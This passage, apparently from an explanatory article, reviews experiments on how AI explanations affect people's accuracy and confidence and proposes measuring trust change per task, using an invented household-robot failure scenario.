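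Another of the experiments shows more directly that confidence can rise when accuracy does not. Twenty-seven people answered each visual puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0 to 49.8 to 48.8 per cent. SmarterArticles quotes the finding that their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. The inspection robot's history of its actions had a similar effect.

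With the logic questions, explanations helped. Eighty people answered ten questions each, with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time:

| Help | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI's answer and an explanation from a language model | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and an explanation by an expert | 55.5% |
| AI's answer only | 48.5% |
| AI's answer and a probability | 47.0% |

People with the language model's explanation also corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 35.0 per cent for people with a probability. We can infer from these figures that people with the explanation were right on about 89 per cent of the questions that the AI answered correctly, while people with the probability were right on 55 per cent. The explanation seems to have helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice.

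A reader can check an explanation of a logic question against the passage. If she is told that the argument confuses correlation with causation, she can reread it. To check a verbal explanation of a visual pattern, she has to turn the words back into shapes, and many people may not bother. SmarterArticles connects this with maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain. But Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the model and the style of explanation together, so we can't tell from their results why explanations helped with one task and not the other.

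Most participants had a background in science or engineering, so people without one might do worse at checking. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a more practical test where evaluators screened real entries to a social impact competition. A language model's recommendations improved their decisions. When the same recommendations came with a written explanation, the evaluators followed them more often, but their decisions were no better than those made without AI.

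### Trust that follows the cause

After a correct diagnosis, Maria's trust should fall only where the cause will make the robot fail again. A wrong request should therefore leave it unchanged, while a training flaw should lower it for other robots of the same model too. The table gives invented chances of success, in per cent, that a well-calibrated person might expect:

| Task | Before the failure | Broken camera | Wrong request | Never learned double-walled glass |
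|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the keys | 90 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Find the double-walled cup | 90 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| Repeat a spoken request | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Neighbour's identical robot finds a double-walled cup | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Average | 91 | 56 | 91 | 51 |

The averages for the broken camera and the training flaw are almost the same, although Maria should treat the robot quite differently in the two cases. A questionnaire that asks how much she trusts the robot overall would miss this. Researchers could instead ask about each task before and after the explanation, and calculate:

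selective change = average drop on tasks the cause affects − average drop on the other tasks

The broken camera affects the first two tasks, so the result is 70 − 0 = 70. A person who lowered every expectation by 35 points would have the same average but a selective change of 0. She would have learned that the robot is worse than she thought, but not which tasks it is worse at.

The last row of tasks is the hardest, because Maria has to lose trust in a robot that has never failed in front of her. The request column is hard in a different way. If Maria named the wrong cup and now trusts the robot less, she needs a clearer account of her request rather than a better apology from the robot.

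None of the experiments on blame or trust repair described here reports this kind of change. The closest results come from the scout robot and from Cohen and colleagues, who measured whether people followed right advice more often than wrong advice. But people can do that with only a confidence figure, without knowing what is broken. Violette and colleagues used the same bottle and bin in every test, so participants' bets can't show whether they expected the robot to do better at something else. The gap may extend beyond trust repair, since *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

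Researchers could start without a new experiment by analysing the separate ratings of each sensor from the 2016 scout robot survey. If the sensor readings helped people diagnose the fault, those who saw them should have rated the camera further below the other sensors than those who saw only a confidence figure did.
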